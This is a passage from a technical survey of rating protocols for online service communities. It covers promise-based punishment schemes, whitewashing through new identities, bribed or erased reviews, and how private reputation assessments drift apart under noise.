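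The gain from halving p₁⁻ fits a result in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (2013), which studies a different setting where agents share information with their neighbours in a fixed network. The paper finds that a two-rating protocol with errors does best when agents with the low rating recover as quickly as possible. The other update probability should equal the cost of sharing divided by the discounted benefit an agent receives, which makes the punishment just large enough to sustain cooperation.

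### Punishing one agent or everyone

The fair plan also limits the damage of each punishment, because the agents who refuse save the cost of serving. For example, suppose the same community has four agents rated 1 and one rated 0. If everyone serves, each agent earns 3 − 1 = 2.

Under the fair plan, an agent rated 1 gets service from everybody. It must serve only if its client is also rated 1, which happens three times in four, so it earns 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. The agent rated 0 gets nothing, since no other agent is rated 0, and must serve whoever asks, so it earns −1. Average welfare is (4 × 2.25 − 1)/5 = 1.6, compared with 2 when everyone serves. Relative to that case, the punished agent loses 3 units and the other four gain 1 in total. Xiao and van der Schaar call this differential punishment.

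Under the serve-none plan, every agent earns 0. The agent rated 0 loses 2 units instead of 3, and the community loses 10 instead of 2.

If strategies are limited to serve-all and serve-none, welfare stays a fixed distance below b − c, however patient the agents are and however the plan depends on the past. The proof, which adapts one by Dellarocas, divides next period's possible rating distributions into good and bad, and lets everyone's future payoff fall after a bad one. The fall must be large enough to deter a server from refusing. But bad distributions also occur when everyone obeys, so all agents sometimes lose even then. When agents are more patient, the required fall is smaller in each period but lasts longer, so the expected loss stays the same.

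The five-agent community illustrates this loss. Suppose a bad report always leads to a rating of 0 and a good one to a rating of 1, and collective punishment follows whenever any agent has a 0. Punishment then occurs 41 per cent of the time when all agents obey, and a single refusal raises this to 93 per cent. Deterring the refusal lowers every agent's payoff by at least 0.41/0.52 = 0.78 per period, to at most 1.22 out of 2.

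It is better to wait for stronger evidence and punish only when five 0s appear at once, which is nine times as likely if one agent refused as if all obeyed. This reduces the expected loss to 0.125, the minimum calculated earlier, and leaves 1.875. However, five 0s appear once in 100,000 periods when everyone obeys, so the punishment would have to cause a loss of 12,500 units to deter anyone. Even ending all service permanently causes a loss that large only if δ is above 0.9998.

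### Promised payoffs

Xiao and van der Schaar therefore keep the fair plan but use it only when needed. The platform carries two numbers from one period to the next, the payoffs it currently promises to an agent rated 1 (v₁) and to an agent rated 0 (v₀). Both are per-period averages that give less weight to later periods, so serving everyone forever is worth b − c.

In each period the platform does the following:

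1. It looks up the current promises and the number of agents with each rating.
2. It picks a plan. If agents hold different ratings, it chooses between serve-all and fair. If they all hold the same rating, the fair plan is identical to serve-all, so it chooses between serve-all and serve-none.
3. It calculates new promises, w₁ and w₀, for the next period.
4. Agents serve or refuse, clients report, and the platform updates the ratings.

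Two linear equations give the new promises:

v₁ = (1 − δ)u₁ + δ[x₁w₁ + (1 − x₁)w₀]

v₀ = (1 − δ)u₀ + δ[x₀w₁ + (1 − x₀)w₀]

Here u₁ and u₀ are this period's payoffs under the chosen plan, and x₁ and x₀ are the chances that an obedient agent now rated 1 or 0 will be rated 1 next period. The old promise must equal an agent's payoff today plus what it can expect from tomorrow's promises. Everything else in the equations is known, so the platform can solve for w₁ and w₀.

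Suppose that δ = 0.95 and the update probabilities are p₁⁺ = 0.98, p₁⁻ = 0.5, p₀⁺ = 0.25 and p₀⁻ = 1. An agent rated 0 can thus regain a 1 only after a good report, and then only one time in four. Let four agents hold a 1 and one hold a 0 throughout, which is close to the long-run average. Starting from promises of 1.74 and 1.44, the calculation runs as follows:

| Period | Promise to agents rated 1 | Promise to agents rated 0 | Gap | Plan |
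|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.44 | 0.30 | Serve-all |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 0.45 | Fair |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.34 | 0.42 | Fair |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 0.37 | Fair |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 0.31 | Serve-all |

When everyone serves in period 1, the gap widens from 0.30 to 0.45. The agents rated 1 get none of the advantage they were promised, and some agents rated 0 will have regained a 1 by the next period, so the promise to those still at 0 has to become worse. Each use of the fair plan narrows the gap, and after three such periods the platform can again let everyone serve.

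The ratings are the same in all five rows, but the plan differs. A stationary strategy would have to punish in every period or in none. Under this update rule, average welfare would be 1.6 with constant punishment, compared with 1.7 over the cycle in the table. The nonstationary strategy depends on the whole history of rating distributions, but the platform only needs to store two numbers, which contain everything that matters about that history.

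### Sets of promises that can be kept

A promise is useless if the platform cannot keep it, and keeping it usually means making another promise. In 1990, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti gave a general way to check that every promise in such a sequence can be kept. They looked for what game theorists now call a self-generating set. For each promise in the set, there must be a plan for today and a promise for tomorrow, also in the set, that together deliver exactly what was promised and leave nobody better off by disobeying today. Because tomorrow's promise meets the same condition, and so on indefinitely, an equilibrium can deliver every promise in the set.

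In the example, an agent rated 0 will stop serving if tomorrow's gap is below 0.263, because a rating of 1 then offers too little gain. Even the fair plan in every period cannot produce a gap above 0.513. For a gap between these limits, the platform can recommend serve-all up to 0.343 and the fair plan above that. The new gap then always lies between the same two limits, as long as the ratings stay four to one.

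The same test shows why patience matters. At δ = 0.9, the gap must stay between 0.556 and 0.921. From a gap of 0.63, serve-all pushes it above this range and the fair plan pushes it below, so the platform has no plan that keeps it there.

Xiao and van der Schaar need a set of promise pairs (v₀, v₁) for every possible distribution of ratings. They use a triangle whose upper right corner lies just below the optimum (b − c, b − c). A straight line divides the triangle, and the platform recommends serve-all on one side and the fair plan on the other. When all agents hold the same rating, only one promise matters and the triangle shrinks to a line segment. They make tomorrow's promise depend only on an agent's own new rating, not on how many others hold a 1, so two equations are enough.

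### Three conditions on the update rule

The construction does not work with every update rule. Let h = c/((N − 1)b). In the five-agent community h is 1/12. Xiao and van der Schaar require that

- a good report leads to a 1 more often than a bad report does, for both ratings: p₁⁺ > 1 − p₁⁻ and p₀⁺ > 1 − p₀⁻.
- obedient agents rated 1 usually keep it: x₁ = (1 − ε)p₁⁺ + ε(1 − p₁⁻) > 1/(1 + h).
- obedient agents rated 0 do not recover too fast: x₀ = (1 − ε)p₀⁺ + ε(1 − p₀⁻) < (1 − p₁⁺)/h.

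Here are the checks for two rules, including the one used above:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| p₁⁺, p₁⁻, p₀⁺, p₀⁻ | 0.99, 0.5, 0.1, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.5, 0.25, 1 |
| Good reports help agents rated 1 | 0.99 > 0.5 | 0.98 > 0.5 |
| Good reports help agents rated 0 | 0.1 > 0.05 | 0.25 > 0 |
| Agents rated 1 keep it | 0.941 > 0.923 | 0.932 > 0.923 |
| Agents rated 0 recover slowly | 0.095 < 0.12 | 0.225 < 0.24 |

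Both rules meet the three conditions, but only rule B works. Under rule A, an agent rated 0 has a 10 per cent chance of rising to 1 after a good report and a 5 per cent chance after a bad one. With one report in ten wrong, serving raises its chance of a 1 by only 0.04, so a 1 must be worth at least 25 units more than a 0 in total. The difference is at most about 23 units, even if the platform recommends the fair plan in every period, so agents rated 0 will refuse to serve. Under rule B, the difference must be at least 5 units and can reach about 11.6. A designer should therefore check the incentives directly as well as the three conditions.

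If p₁⁺ were 1, the right side of the last condition would be zero, and no agent could ever recover from a 0. The platform must therefore sometimes demote agents who received a good report, one time in fifty under rule B. Agents would find these demotions hard to accept, and they add to the number of undeserved 0s.

The conditions also become much stricter as the community grows, because h shrinks. With 1,000 agents, b = 10 and c = 1, an obedient agent rated 1 must keep its rating in more than 99.99 per cent of periods. If one report in five is wrong, a server may then lose its 1 after at most one bad report in 2,000. Serving a request would raise its chance of keeping the 1 by no more than 0.0003, so holding a 1 would have to be worth more than 3,000 units. In the running example, agents stay for ten periods on average and gain at most 10 per period, so a 1 could not be worth that much.

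### How close two ratings can come to the optimum

Xiao and van der Schaar's main theorem covers any error rate below one half and any small loss ξ. They claim that if agents are patient enough, each agent's average payoff is at least b − c − ξ, whatever the starting ratings. Two ratings and three plans are enough to achieve this, and a single update rule works for every discount factor δ above the threshold.

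The proof does not support a claim this strong. The version in the preprint's appendix assumes that the gap between the two promises always stays above a fixed minimum, which depends on ξ but not on δ. In the five-agent community the minimum is 0.436ξ, or 0.087 for a loss of 0.2. But the update equations also limit how large the gap can be. Under rule B, an obedient agent rated 0 regains a 1 after four or five periods on average, so holding a 0 can reduce its total payoff by at most about 11.6 units. This total has a smaller effect on the average payoff of a more patient agent. The largest gap the platform can deliver is 0.51 at δ = 0.95, 0.11 at δ = 0.99 and 0.012 at δ = 0.999. For a loss of 0.2, the gap at δ = 0.999 is therefore below the minimum that the proof assumes.

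The minimum punishment calculated earlier suggests that the theorem is false, not just that its proof fails. In the five-agent community, an obedient server must expect to lose at least 0.125 per request. The platform can impose that loss only by having servers refuse the agent's requests. With each refusal, the client loses 3 and the server saves 1, so the community loses about two thirds of what the client loses. The community's loss is roughly 0.08 per agent per period, or 4 per cent of the optimum, and greater patience does not reduce it.

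A simple scheme comes close to that limit. All four update probabilities are 1, and each period the platform recommends the fair plan with probability 0.45 and serve-all otherwise. If agents are very patient, welfare is about 0.96 of the optimum. Rule B updates its promises carefully but does worse, because about a fifth of the agents hold a 0 at any time.

To get closer to the optimum, the platform would need a separate promise for each agent. A false report about one agent could then lower its promise and raise everyone else's by the same total. Since false reports affect all agents equally often, most of these changes would cancel out over time, and servers would have to refuse an agent only when its promise had fallen far behind. The changes can't cancel out under shared promises, because every agent rated 1 gets the same promise regardless of its past. Xiao and van der Schaar note that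 an existing folk theorem for games with changing conditions does reach the optimum when strategies can use the history of every agent's rating. They ruled out such strategies because a platform may not want to publish individual ratings and agents could not keep track of them.

### What the simulations show

The simulations in the same work use ten agents, again with b = 3 and c = 1. One of them follows the platform's recommendations over seven periods and compares them with those of a stationary rule that recommends serve-all if at least half the agents hold a 1 and the fair plan otherwise:

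| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rated 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Stationary rule | All | All | All | Fair | All | Fair | All |
| Promise-based rule | All | All | All | Fair | All | All | All |

In periods 3 and 5, six agents have a rating of 0. The stationary rule punishes them in both periods. The promise-based rule punishes them in period 3 but lets everyone serve in period 5, because the earlier punishment closed enough of the gap.

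In a second simulation, the best stationary rules of this threshold type lose welfare steadily as errors become more common, reaching zero once more than about 40 per cent of reports are wrong. Xiao and van der Schaar compare this with the near-optimal welfare that their theorem predicts, so the comparison depends on the theorem. They also tested only stationary rules with two plans and a single threshold. With ten agents, there are 3¹¹ (about 177,000) stationary strategies for every update rule, and they did not search them all.

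They also plot how patient agents must be for their method to work. The required patience is higher when the designer tolerates less loss, and it first falls and then rises as the error rate grows. When errors are very rare, the update rule has to keep agents at 0 for a long time, and only patient agents will accept such long punishments. As errors become more common, this effect weakens, but reports also reveal less about who refused.

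The remaining simulation tests what happens if the designer misjudges the error rate ε. If the estimate is off by less than half, welfare changes by less than 5 per cent, though the changes are larger when the true error rate is high. This robustness is reassuring because the gap between promises has to stay within narrow limits. However, the simulation did not vary b, c and δ, which the platform also uses to calculate its promises.

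### What the scheme asks of a platform

The theorem requires a high level of patience. The paper gives the threshold for δ as the largest of three formulas. In the five-agent community under rule B, the simplest formula alone requires δ of at least 0.983 for a loss of 10 per cent of the optimum and 0.998 for a loss of 1 per cent. The example community has δ = 0.72. The theorem's proof fails, so even agents who meet the threshold are not guaranteed the welfare stated in the theorem.

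Clients must also report honestly. Xiao and van der Schaar suggest that the platform assess the service itself if clients might lie for gain, though its assessments would also contain errors. Having the platform do this is realistic for a file transfer that it can check automatically, but much less so for a translation.

Finally, the plan has to reach everybody, because the recommendations can now change each period. If everyone is supposed to serve this period, a server rated 1 that misses the announcement may follow last period's plan and refuse a client rated 0. That server is then likely to receive a bad report.

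A designer can keep most of the benefit without calculating any promises. In the example community, the platform draws lots at the start of each period, announcing the fair plan with probability 0.3 and serve-all otherwise. A rating of 1 is worth 8.38 more than a rating of 0 under the fair plan and nothing extra under serve-all, so the rating gap averages 2.51. The incentive is 0.432 × 2.51 = 1.09, which is above the cost of 1. Servers refuse only 4.4 per cent of requests, and welfare is 8.60, compared with 7.67 when the platform always uses the fair plan and 8.56 for the best four-rating protocol. Lowering the probability to 0.28 would add only 0.03 to welfare and leave the incentive barely above the cost.

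The draw must come after the previous period's requests. If agents knew in advance that everyone would serve next period, a rating of 1 would bring them no extra benefit, and they would have no reason to serve today. Because the same draw applies to the whole community, this lottery treats agents with the same rating alike, unlike a random drop.

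## Protecting ratings against new identities, false reports and disagreement

The calculations so far assume that agents keep one identity for as long as they stay, that reports are wrong only by accident, and that everyone sees the same ratings. Online, an agent can often register again under another name, a client can lie or fail to report, and users may trust their own impressions over the official ratings. Each of these weakens the link between how a server behaves now and how others treat it later.

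### New identities

Suppose Ben's rating has just dropped to 0. Under FF/DF, the example community's best two-rating protocol, a rating of 1 is worth 8.38 more than a 0. Newcomers start at 1, so Ben will whitewash, closing his account and opening another, if that costs him less than 8.38. Zhang and colleagues call a protocol whitewash-proof if a new identity costs at least as much as any agent would gain by rejoining at the starting rating. They prove that every protocol is whitewash-proof if the cost is at least the upper limit on the difference in value between any two ratings, which is 25.9 in this community.

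Cooperation can survive a cheaper identity. If a new identity costs 5, every agent whose rating drops to 0 will buy one, so all agents hold a 1 and get service. A bad report then makes an agent pay 5 instead of going through a period with little service. That loss still deters refusals, because 0.432 × 5 = 2.16, which is more than the cost of serving. Deterrence fails when a new identity costs less than 2.31, the smallest rating gap that passes the incentive test. If newcomers start with the top rating, a punishment can never hurt an agent more than the price of a new identity.

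Whitewashing can make a community's ratings look excellent. In the example community, 10 per cent of accounts are normally new each period and 18 per cent are rated 0. If everyone with a 0 rejoined with a new account, new accounts would make up 28 per cent and the 0s would disappear. An operator should therefore compare the number of new accounts with the number of new people it expects.

### Starting newcomers at the bottom

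The simplest remedy is to give newcomers the lowest rating, 0, so that nobody can gain by rejoining. But this punishes newcomers who have done nothing wrong. It also raises the share of agents rated 0 from 18 to 28 per cent, because 10 per cent of agents are new, so more requests go unanswered under any fixed strategy that refuses clients rated 0.

The designer can choose the strategy again, however, and the choice changes:

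| Strategy | Incentive, newcomers start at 1 | Welfare | Incentive, newcomers start at 0 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF/FF: only servers rated 0 refuse clients rated 0 | 0.70 (fails) | 8.71 | 1.09 | 8.29 |
| FF/DF: only servers rated 1 refuse them | 3.62 | 7.67 | 3.23 | 7.19 |
| DF/DF: all servers refuse them | 4.32 | 7.38 | 4.32 | 6.48 |

Welfare falls in every row, but the mildest strategy, DF/FF, now passes the test. It failed before because too few servers were rated 0 to make the threat credible, and newcomers now add enough of them. The rating gap rises from 1.62 to 0.28 × 9 = 2.52, and the incentive rises to 0.432 × 2.52 = 1.09. Welfare is (1 − 0.28²) × 9 = 8.29. The community is therefore safe from whitewashing, and its welfare is 0.62 higher than under its previous best two-rating protocol.

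This gain exists only in a narrow range of costs. Starting newcomers at 0 instead of 1 raises the highest cost at which DF/FF works from 0.72 to 1.08. Below 0.72, DF/FF works with either start, and the lower start only adds refusals. Above 1.08, the designer needs FF/DF either way. If serving costs 2, welfare is 6.82 with newcomers at the top and 6.39 with newcomers at the bottom, so protection against whitewashing lowers welfare by 0.43. With four ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that starting newcomers at the top gave the highest welfare but prevented whitewashing only when the cost of serving was low. At higher costs where some cooperation was still possible, the best choice was to start them at 0.

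### The price of cheap pseudonyms

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a cleverer scheme could avoid mistreating newcomers. In their model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the partner loses 1. A fraction α of players leaves each period. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but anyone can take a new identifier for free.

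If identifiers were permanent, players could defect for one period against anyone who had just broken the rules. When new identifiers are free, a rule-breaker can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. One alternative is for everyone to defect forever after any defection. Changing names doesn't avoid that punishment, but a single mistake or malicious act ends cooperation for good, as with the spreading defection that Kandori studied.

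In the "paying your dues" strategy, newcomers cooperate with veterans, and a public random signal determines each period whether veterans defect against newcomers, much like the platform's draw between the fair plan and serve-all in the previous section. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, veterans need to defect against newcomers with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. Average payoffs are then 1 − α/(2 − α) of the maximum. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the probability is about 58 per cent and average payoffs are 94.7 per cent of the maximum.

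Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which veterans defect against newcomers. Nobody can distinguish a newcomer from a returning cheat, so cheats get the same treatment as newcomers. Veterans must therefore expect payoffs far enough above newcomers' that defecting once and returning under a new name gains them nothing. Having veterans defect against newcomers creates this difference with the smallest total loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses.

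The same reasoning improves the protocol for the example community. Dues-paying, in which established members refuse newcomers and newcomers serve everyone, has the same pattern as FF/DF with newcomers at 0. Using it in every period is harsher than necessary, so the platform can announce it for one period in three and serve-all otherwise. The rating gap is then 7.48/3 = 2.49, the incentive is 1.08, and welfare is 8.40, which is higher than the 8.29 of DF/FF. The protocol is still whitewash-proof, and it also works when reporting is more accurate. If only one report in ten were wrong, DF/FF would narrowly fail with an incentive of 0.985, whereas this protocol would pass with 1.59.

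Dues take many forms outside the model. Friedman and Resnick report that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. In the example community, a fee of 2.5 per identity would deter refusals, since 0.432 × 2.5 = 1.08. If the operator shared the proceeds equally among members, the fee would only transfer money between them, all requests could be fulfilled, and welfare would be 9. If the fee were instead a tedious registration process, the effort would be lost. New and returning members together make up 28 per cent of accounts, so the loss would be 0.28 × 2.5 = 0.70 per agent, about the same as the loss from starting newcomers at 0 under DF/FF.

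Fees work less well when members differ. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten periods on average, and money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. The fee must exceed 100 to stop a wealthy player from defecting and rejoining, but a poor player cannot expect to gain more than 10 over their whole time as a member. Sharing the fee revenue among members also gives them a reason to stay after they have lost interest.

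Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who is asking, then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter inside a sealed envelope by signing the outside if the envelope contains carbon paper. The intermediary doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom, and members need not reveal their names to each other. Members can treat anyone without such an identifier as untrustworthy, and the community can welcome newcomers at the top rating because a cheat can't become a newcomer again. The scheme requires the intermediary to be able to tell whether two applications come from the same person.

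### Who has a reason to lie

In the gift-giving protocol, a client's report does not affect its own rating, so the client has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Any small favour, threat or feeling can change what it reports.

Fear of retaliation was an early problem on eBay, where buyers and sellers could comment on each other. Friedman and Resnick note that in 1998 the founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted. Users had apparently held back because they feared getting the same in return. Sellers could also pay buyers to avoid negative comments. After a mishap, one seller sent a buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to post a negative comment.

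The resulting records are hard to interpret. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that 99.3 per cent of reviews on eBay were positive even though many buyers were dissatisfied. Pei treats this as suggestive evidence that sellers get bad records removed, but buyers' fear, politeness and indifference would produce the same figure. Nosko and Tadelis detected the problem by comparing the reviews with a survey and with complaints to customer service. An operator needs a similar second source, because reviews can be mostly positive either when sellers are good or when dissatisfied buyers stay silent.

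Inflated ratings also change which part of the record is informative. Livingston found that sales on eBay depended mostly on the number of good reviews, because bad ones were rare. But two studies from 2000, cited by Friedman and Resnick, found that negative comments lowered prices for some kinds of product and that positive comments had no clear effect.

Silence alone destroys incentives only if it is very common. Suppose that clients complain only when a server has refused them, that some refused clients stay silent, and that a complaint counts only if the client was rated 1. If all servers refuse clients rated 0, the rating gap is 10, so a refusal lowers the server's expected payoff by 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 times the chance of a complaint. Complaints from one refused client in seven are enough to deter refusals. This holds only if servers don't know who will complain. A server that can identify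 silent clients, or pay clients to stay silent, can refuse them without risking a complaint.

### Bribes and erased records

Under FF/DF with newcomers at 1, a good report instead of a bad one is worth 0.72 × 8.38 = 6.03 to a server. A server that refuses a request saves 1, so it can offer the client 0.5 to falsely report a service and still gain. The client gains too, since it has already missed the service. A dishonest client can also threaten an honest server with a false complaint, and the server would rather pay up to 6.03 than receive one. Harsher punishments strengthen both incentives by making a good report worth more.

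Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies what happens when agents can remove reports about themselves. Agents from two large populations meet in random pairs. After each encounter, an agent sees the signal about its own action and may erase it. Future partners see only the remaining signals, not how often the agent has played, much as a restaurant's Yelp page shows its ratings but not how many people ate there.

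An agent that can erase a signal can always keep the record it has, so its prospects never get worse. The threat of a worse record therefore can't motivate it to cooperate, and only the chance of a better one can. Each time the agent cooperates, its prospects must improve by enough to make up for what it gives up. Because those prospects have an upper limit, the agent can have a reason to cooperate only a limited number of times in its life.

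Pei's proof gives the limit. In the two-sided version of the running example, payoffs range from −1 to 10, and the limit is 11δ/(1 − δ). The discount factor β stays at 0.8 while the expected lifetime varies:

| Expected lifetime in periods | Most times an agent can have reason to cooperate | Highest possible rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | No restriction |
| 100 | 42 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |

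Longer membership normally helps cooperation, but here it leaves the community full of old agents with excellent records and nothing more to gain. The table gives upper bounds, so actual outcomes can be worse. If helping lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, as in this example, Pei shows that nobody cooperates in any equilibrium that would survive small private differences in the agents' payoffs. Cooperation is possible for intermediate lifetimes if cooperating lowers an agent's payoff less when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. Agents who have never cooperated then help those who have, and those who have cooperated once defect for the rest of their lives. Clark and colleagues found nearly the opposite condition for records that agents could not erase.

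Erasing records also hurts honest sellers. In Pei's 2023 model, a long-lived firm is either honest, always supplying quality and never erasing records, or opportunistic. Customers can't observe erased records, so a long good record is the only evidence of honesty. If honest firms last a long time, a short record looks suspicious, and an opportunistic firm must spend so long building trust that its average payoff falls almost to what it would earn with no trust at all. This happens however small the share of opportunistic firms, provided firms live long enough. An honest firm with the same costs does no better. Publishing only part of their record would not help honest firms unless most firms were honest to begin with.

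These results require only that erasing a review cost the seller less than cooperating. A gift card may be enough to get a customer to delete a bad review, because the customer's loss has already happened. Pei argues that buying false praise would cost more, since many people write reviews to share their opinion or to reward and punish sellers, and would rather write nothing than lie.

### Making reports more reliable

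Retaliation is the easiest problem to prevent. eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative feedback for buyers in 2008. A platform that needs reports from both sides can instead keep each one hidden until both have arrived. The gift-giving protocol collects reports only from clients, but the operator should also avoid telling servers who complained.

The operator can counter erasure because it knows that a transaction took place, whereas Pei's theorem requires that a removed report leave no trace. If the operator counts a missing report as a bad one, paying for silence becomes useless, but clients who simply forget to report also lower ratings. If three clients in ten never reported, an obedient server would get a bad mark 44 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. Showing how many transactions went unreviewed is less harsh on servers, but customers must then work out what the missing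 reviews mean.

Paying for truthful reports requires something to compare them with. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each reviewer according to how well their review predicts another reviewer's. It suits restaurants and translators, because their underlying quality affects both reviews. In the example community, however, all servers have the same abilities and all of them obey, and a false report about Monday's request gives no information about Tuesday's. One client's report therefore can't help to predict another's, so the method has no basis for rewarding truthful reports.

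There the platform must check the same transaction the client reported on. Suppose it checks one report in ten accurately and fines clients whose reports prove false. The fine must exceed 60 to deter a bribe of up to 6.03. One honest client in five files a wrong report, so honest clients would pay 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.2 per period on average, more than it costs them to serve.

Milder punishments also reduce the fine needed to deter false reports. If the platform announces the fair plan in only 30 per cent of periods, as in the previous section, the rating gap is 2.51 and a false report is worth 1.81. A fine of about 18 is then enough, and honest clients pay 0.36 per period. The operator can return the fines to the members in equal shares. The smaller rating gap also reduces the gain from whitewashing to 2.51, so a designer who expects dishonesty has reasons beyond welfare to keep the gap close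 to its minimum.

### When observers keep their own ratings

Without a platform, each agent has to remember its own opinion of everyone else, and even honest mistakes can spread disagreement. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Ben refused to help somebody last week, so she refuses to help him, thinking he deserves it. Carla, who has a good opinion of Ben, lowers her opinion of Ann for refusing him. Dev shares Ann's opinion of Ben and thinks she behaved properly, so Ann's mistake about Ben has led to a disagreement about her as well.

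Under stern judging, which approves of helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, misperceptions erode agreement between observers. Two observers reach the same verdict on a donor if they agree about the recipient and opposite verdicts if they disagree, unless exactly one of them misperceives the donor's action, which reverses the outcome. If each observer errs independently 5 per cent of the time, exactly one errs 9.5 per cent of the time. Starting from full agreement, two observers agree about 90.5 per cent of donors after judging everyone once, 82.8 per cent after two rounds, and 56 per cent after ten. Agreement approaches 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. At that point, helping someone improves a donor's standing with half the observers and damages it with the other half, so nobody has a reason to help.

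Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading eight rules this way. In each round of their simulation, one player could help another. Each of the other players saw the action with probability 0.9, mistook it for its opposite with probability 0.05, and updated a private opinion of the donor. Players following each rule competed with players who always help and players who always refuse. The population had 50 members, helping gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up, and players tended to imitate those with higher payoffs.

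Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, repeated the test with finer opinions. Each player kept a score from −5 to 5 for everybody else, added a point for an action it judged good, took one off for an action it judged bad, and treated anyone with a score of at least 0 as good. The table shows how much of the time the population used each rule:

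| Rule | Good or bad only (Hilbe and colleagues) | Scores from −5 to 5 (Schmid and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30% | Over 80% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89% | Over 80% |
| L3 to L5 | 0.5% or less | Little |
| L6, stern judging | 0% | Little |
| L7, staying | 24% | Over 80% |
| L8, judging | 50%, without cooperation | Almost 70% |

With only two labels, stern judging ended up assigning ratings at random, and the judging rule came to rate everyone as bad. Consistent standing was the only rule that clearly held up, but even it rarely raised cooperation above 65 per cent. Its users always recovered from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occurred in the meantime.

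Finer scores help because one mistake no longer changes how a player treats someone. An agent with a score of 5 must receive six more bad marks than good ones before an observer treats it as bad. The standing, consistent standing and staying norms reached cooperation rates of almost 90 per cent, and remained above 80 per cent when observers misperceived one action in ten.

L3 to L6 fail for a different reason, which finer scores don't fix. Under all four, a bad player gets a good rating for refusing another bad player, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that followers of these rules, using only two labels, rated between 31 and 50 per cent of persistent defectors as good. A designer who can't guarantee a shared record should therefore rule out stern judging and simple standing. The standing rule, the best of the eight for the example community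 when ratings are shared, remains a candidate.

Schmid and colleagues found that an intermediate number of scores worked best, because a long scale also slows the correction of undeserved good reputations. Moving from two scores to three cut the use of consistent standing from 89 to 46 per cent. Their players also have an advantage over members of the example community, because their payoffs are averaged over a very long series of rounds. An agent that stays for ten periods on average could refuse several requests before its score on a scale from −5 to 5 fell low enough to affect it. With four public ratings and one-step drops, the incentive had already fallen to 0.11.

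### Gossip and shared records

Observers can also limit drift by sharing their judgements. In the stern judging example, if the whole community settled on one verdict after one encounter in ten, two observers would agree about 68 per cent of donors in the long run. Doing so after half of encounters would raise this to 92 per cent. The community must settle verdicts often because each unresolved disagreement about a recipient produces new ones about donors.

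Recent work treats this sharing as part of the mechanism. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) names gossip and institutions that broadcast information as the two routes to shared reputations. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (2024) describes how, without shared reputations, bad reputations cascade and end in defection. In their 2025 paper on stability under noise, Glynatsi and colleagues call public assessment a strong idealisation, but they cite recent work that unites the public and private models in one framework. Results for shared ratings can therefore serve as a starting point for studying communities that only partly agree.

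Gossip brings back the problem of false reports. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (2021) argues that gossip can sustain cooperation only if it carries real information, and considers cross-checking as a safeguard. According to *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (2024), how far indirect reciprocity can maintain cooperation depends on whether the gossip is true. Even honest gossipers take a risk, since the target may find out who spoke (*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, 2021), much as eBay buyers fear retaliation.

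A platform that publishes a single rating removes the drift, because its errors are the same for everybody, but users may still not see the rating when they need it. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) treat such gaps in information as a separate threat to cooperation. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) searched all rules that judge a donor by its action and the recipient's reputation, which could be good, bad or unknown. Cooperation survived only when donors helped good and unknown recipients and refused bad ones. If donor and observer always had the same information about the recipient, the chance of knowing a reputation had to exceed c/b, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model of image scoring.

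In the example community, the threshold is higher than c/b = 0.1 because agents are impatient and some reports are faulty. Suppose newcomers start at 1, servers refuse clients they can see are rated 0, and the platform knows which ratings it displayed. If a server sees its client's rating with probability q, the rating gap is 10q and the incentive is 4.32q, so q must be at least 0.23. Above that level, failing to display some ratings does not lower welfare, because some agents with undeserved 0s still get served. If servers saw the rating for only a quarter of requests, the incentive would be 1.08 and welfare would be 8.60, compared with welfare of 7.38 if they always saw it.

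## Deciding between a finite rating and the full history

A scheme that uses the full public history can copy any rating protocol, because anyone who knows everything that happened can work out every rating, so in principle it never does worse. A designer needs to know how much better it can do, and whether the improvement requires the whole history or only a few more facts about it.

### What full-history schemes can do

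The simplest full-history scheme is grim trigger, in which everyone cooperates until the first offence and nobody cooperates afterwards. If everyone sees every action, it requires no more patience from members of a community of 1,000 than from two permanent partners. But a single accidental refusal ends cooperation permanently. If members refused by mistake once in 10,000 requests, somebody in that community would do so in about one period in ten, and cooperation would last roughly ten periods.

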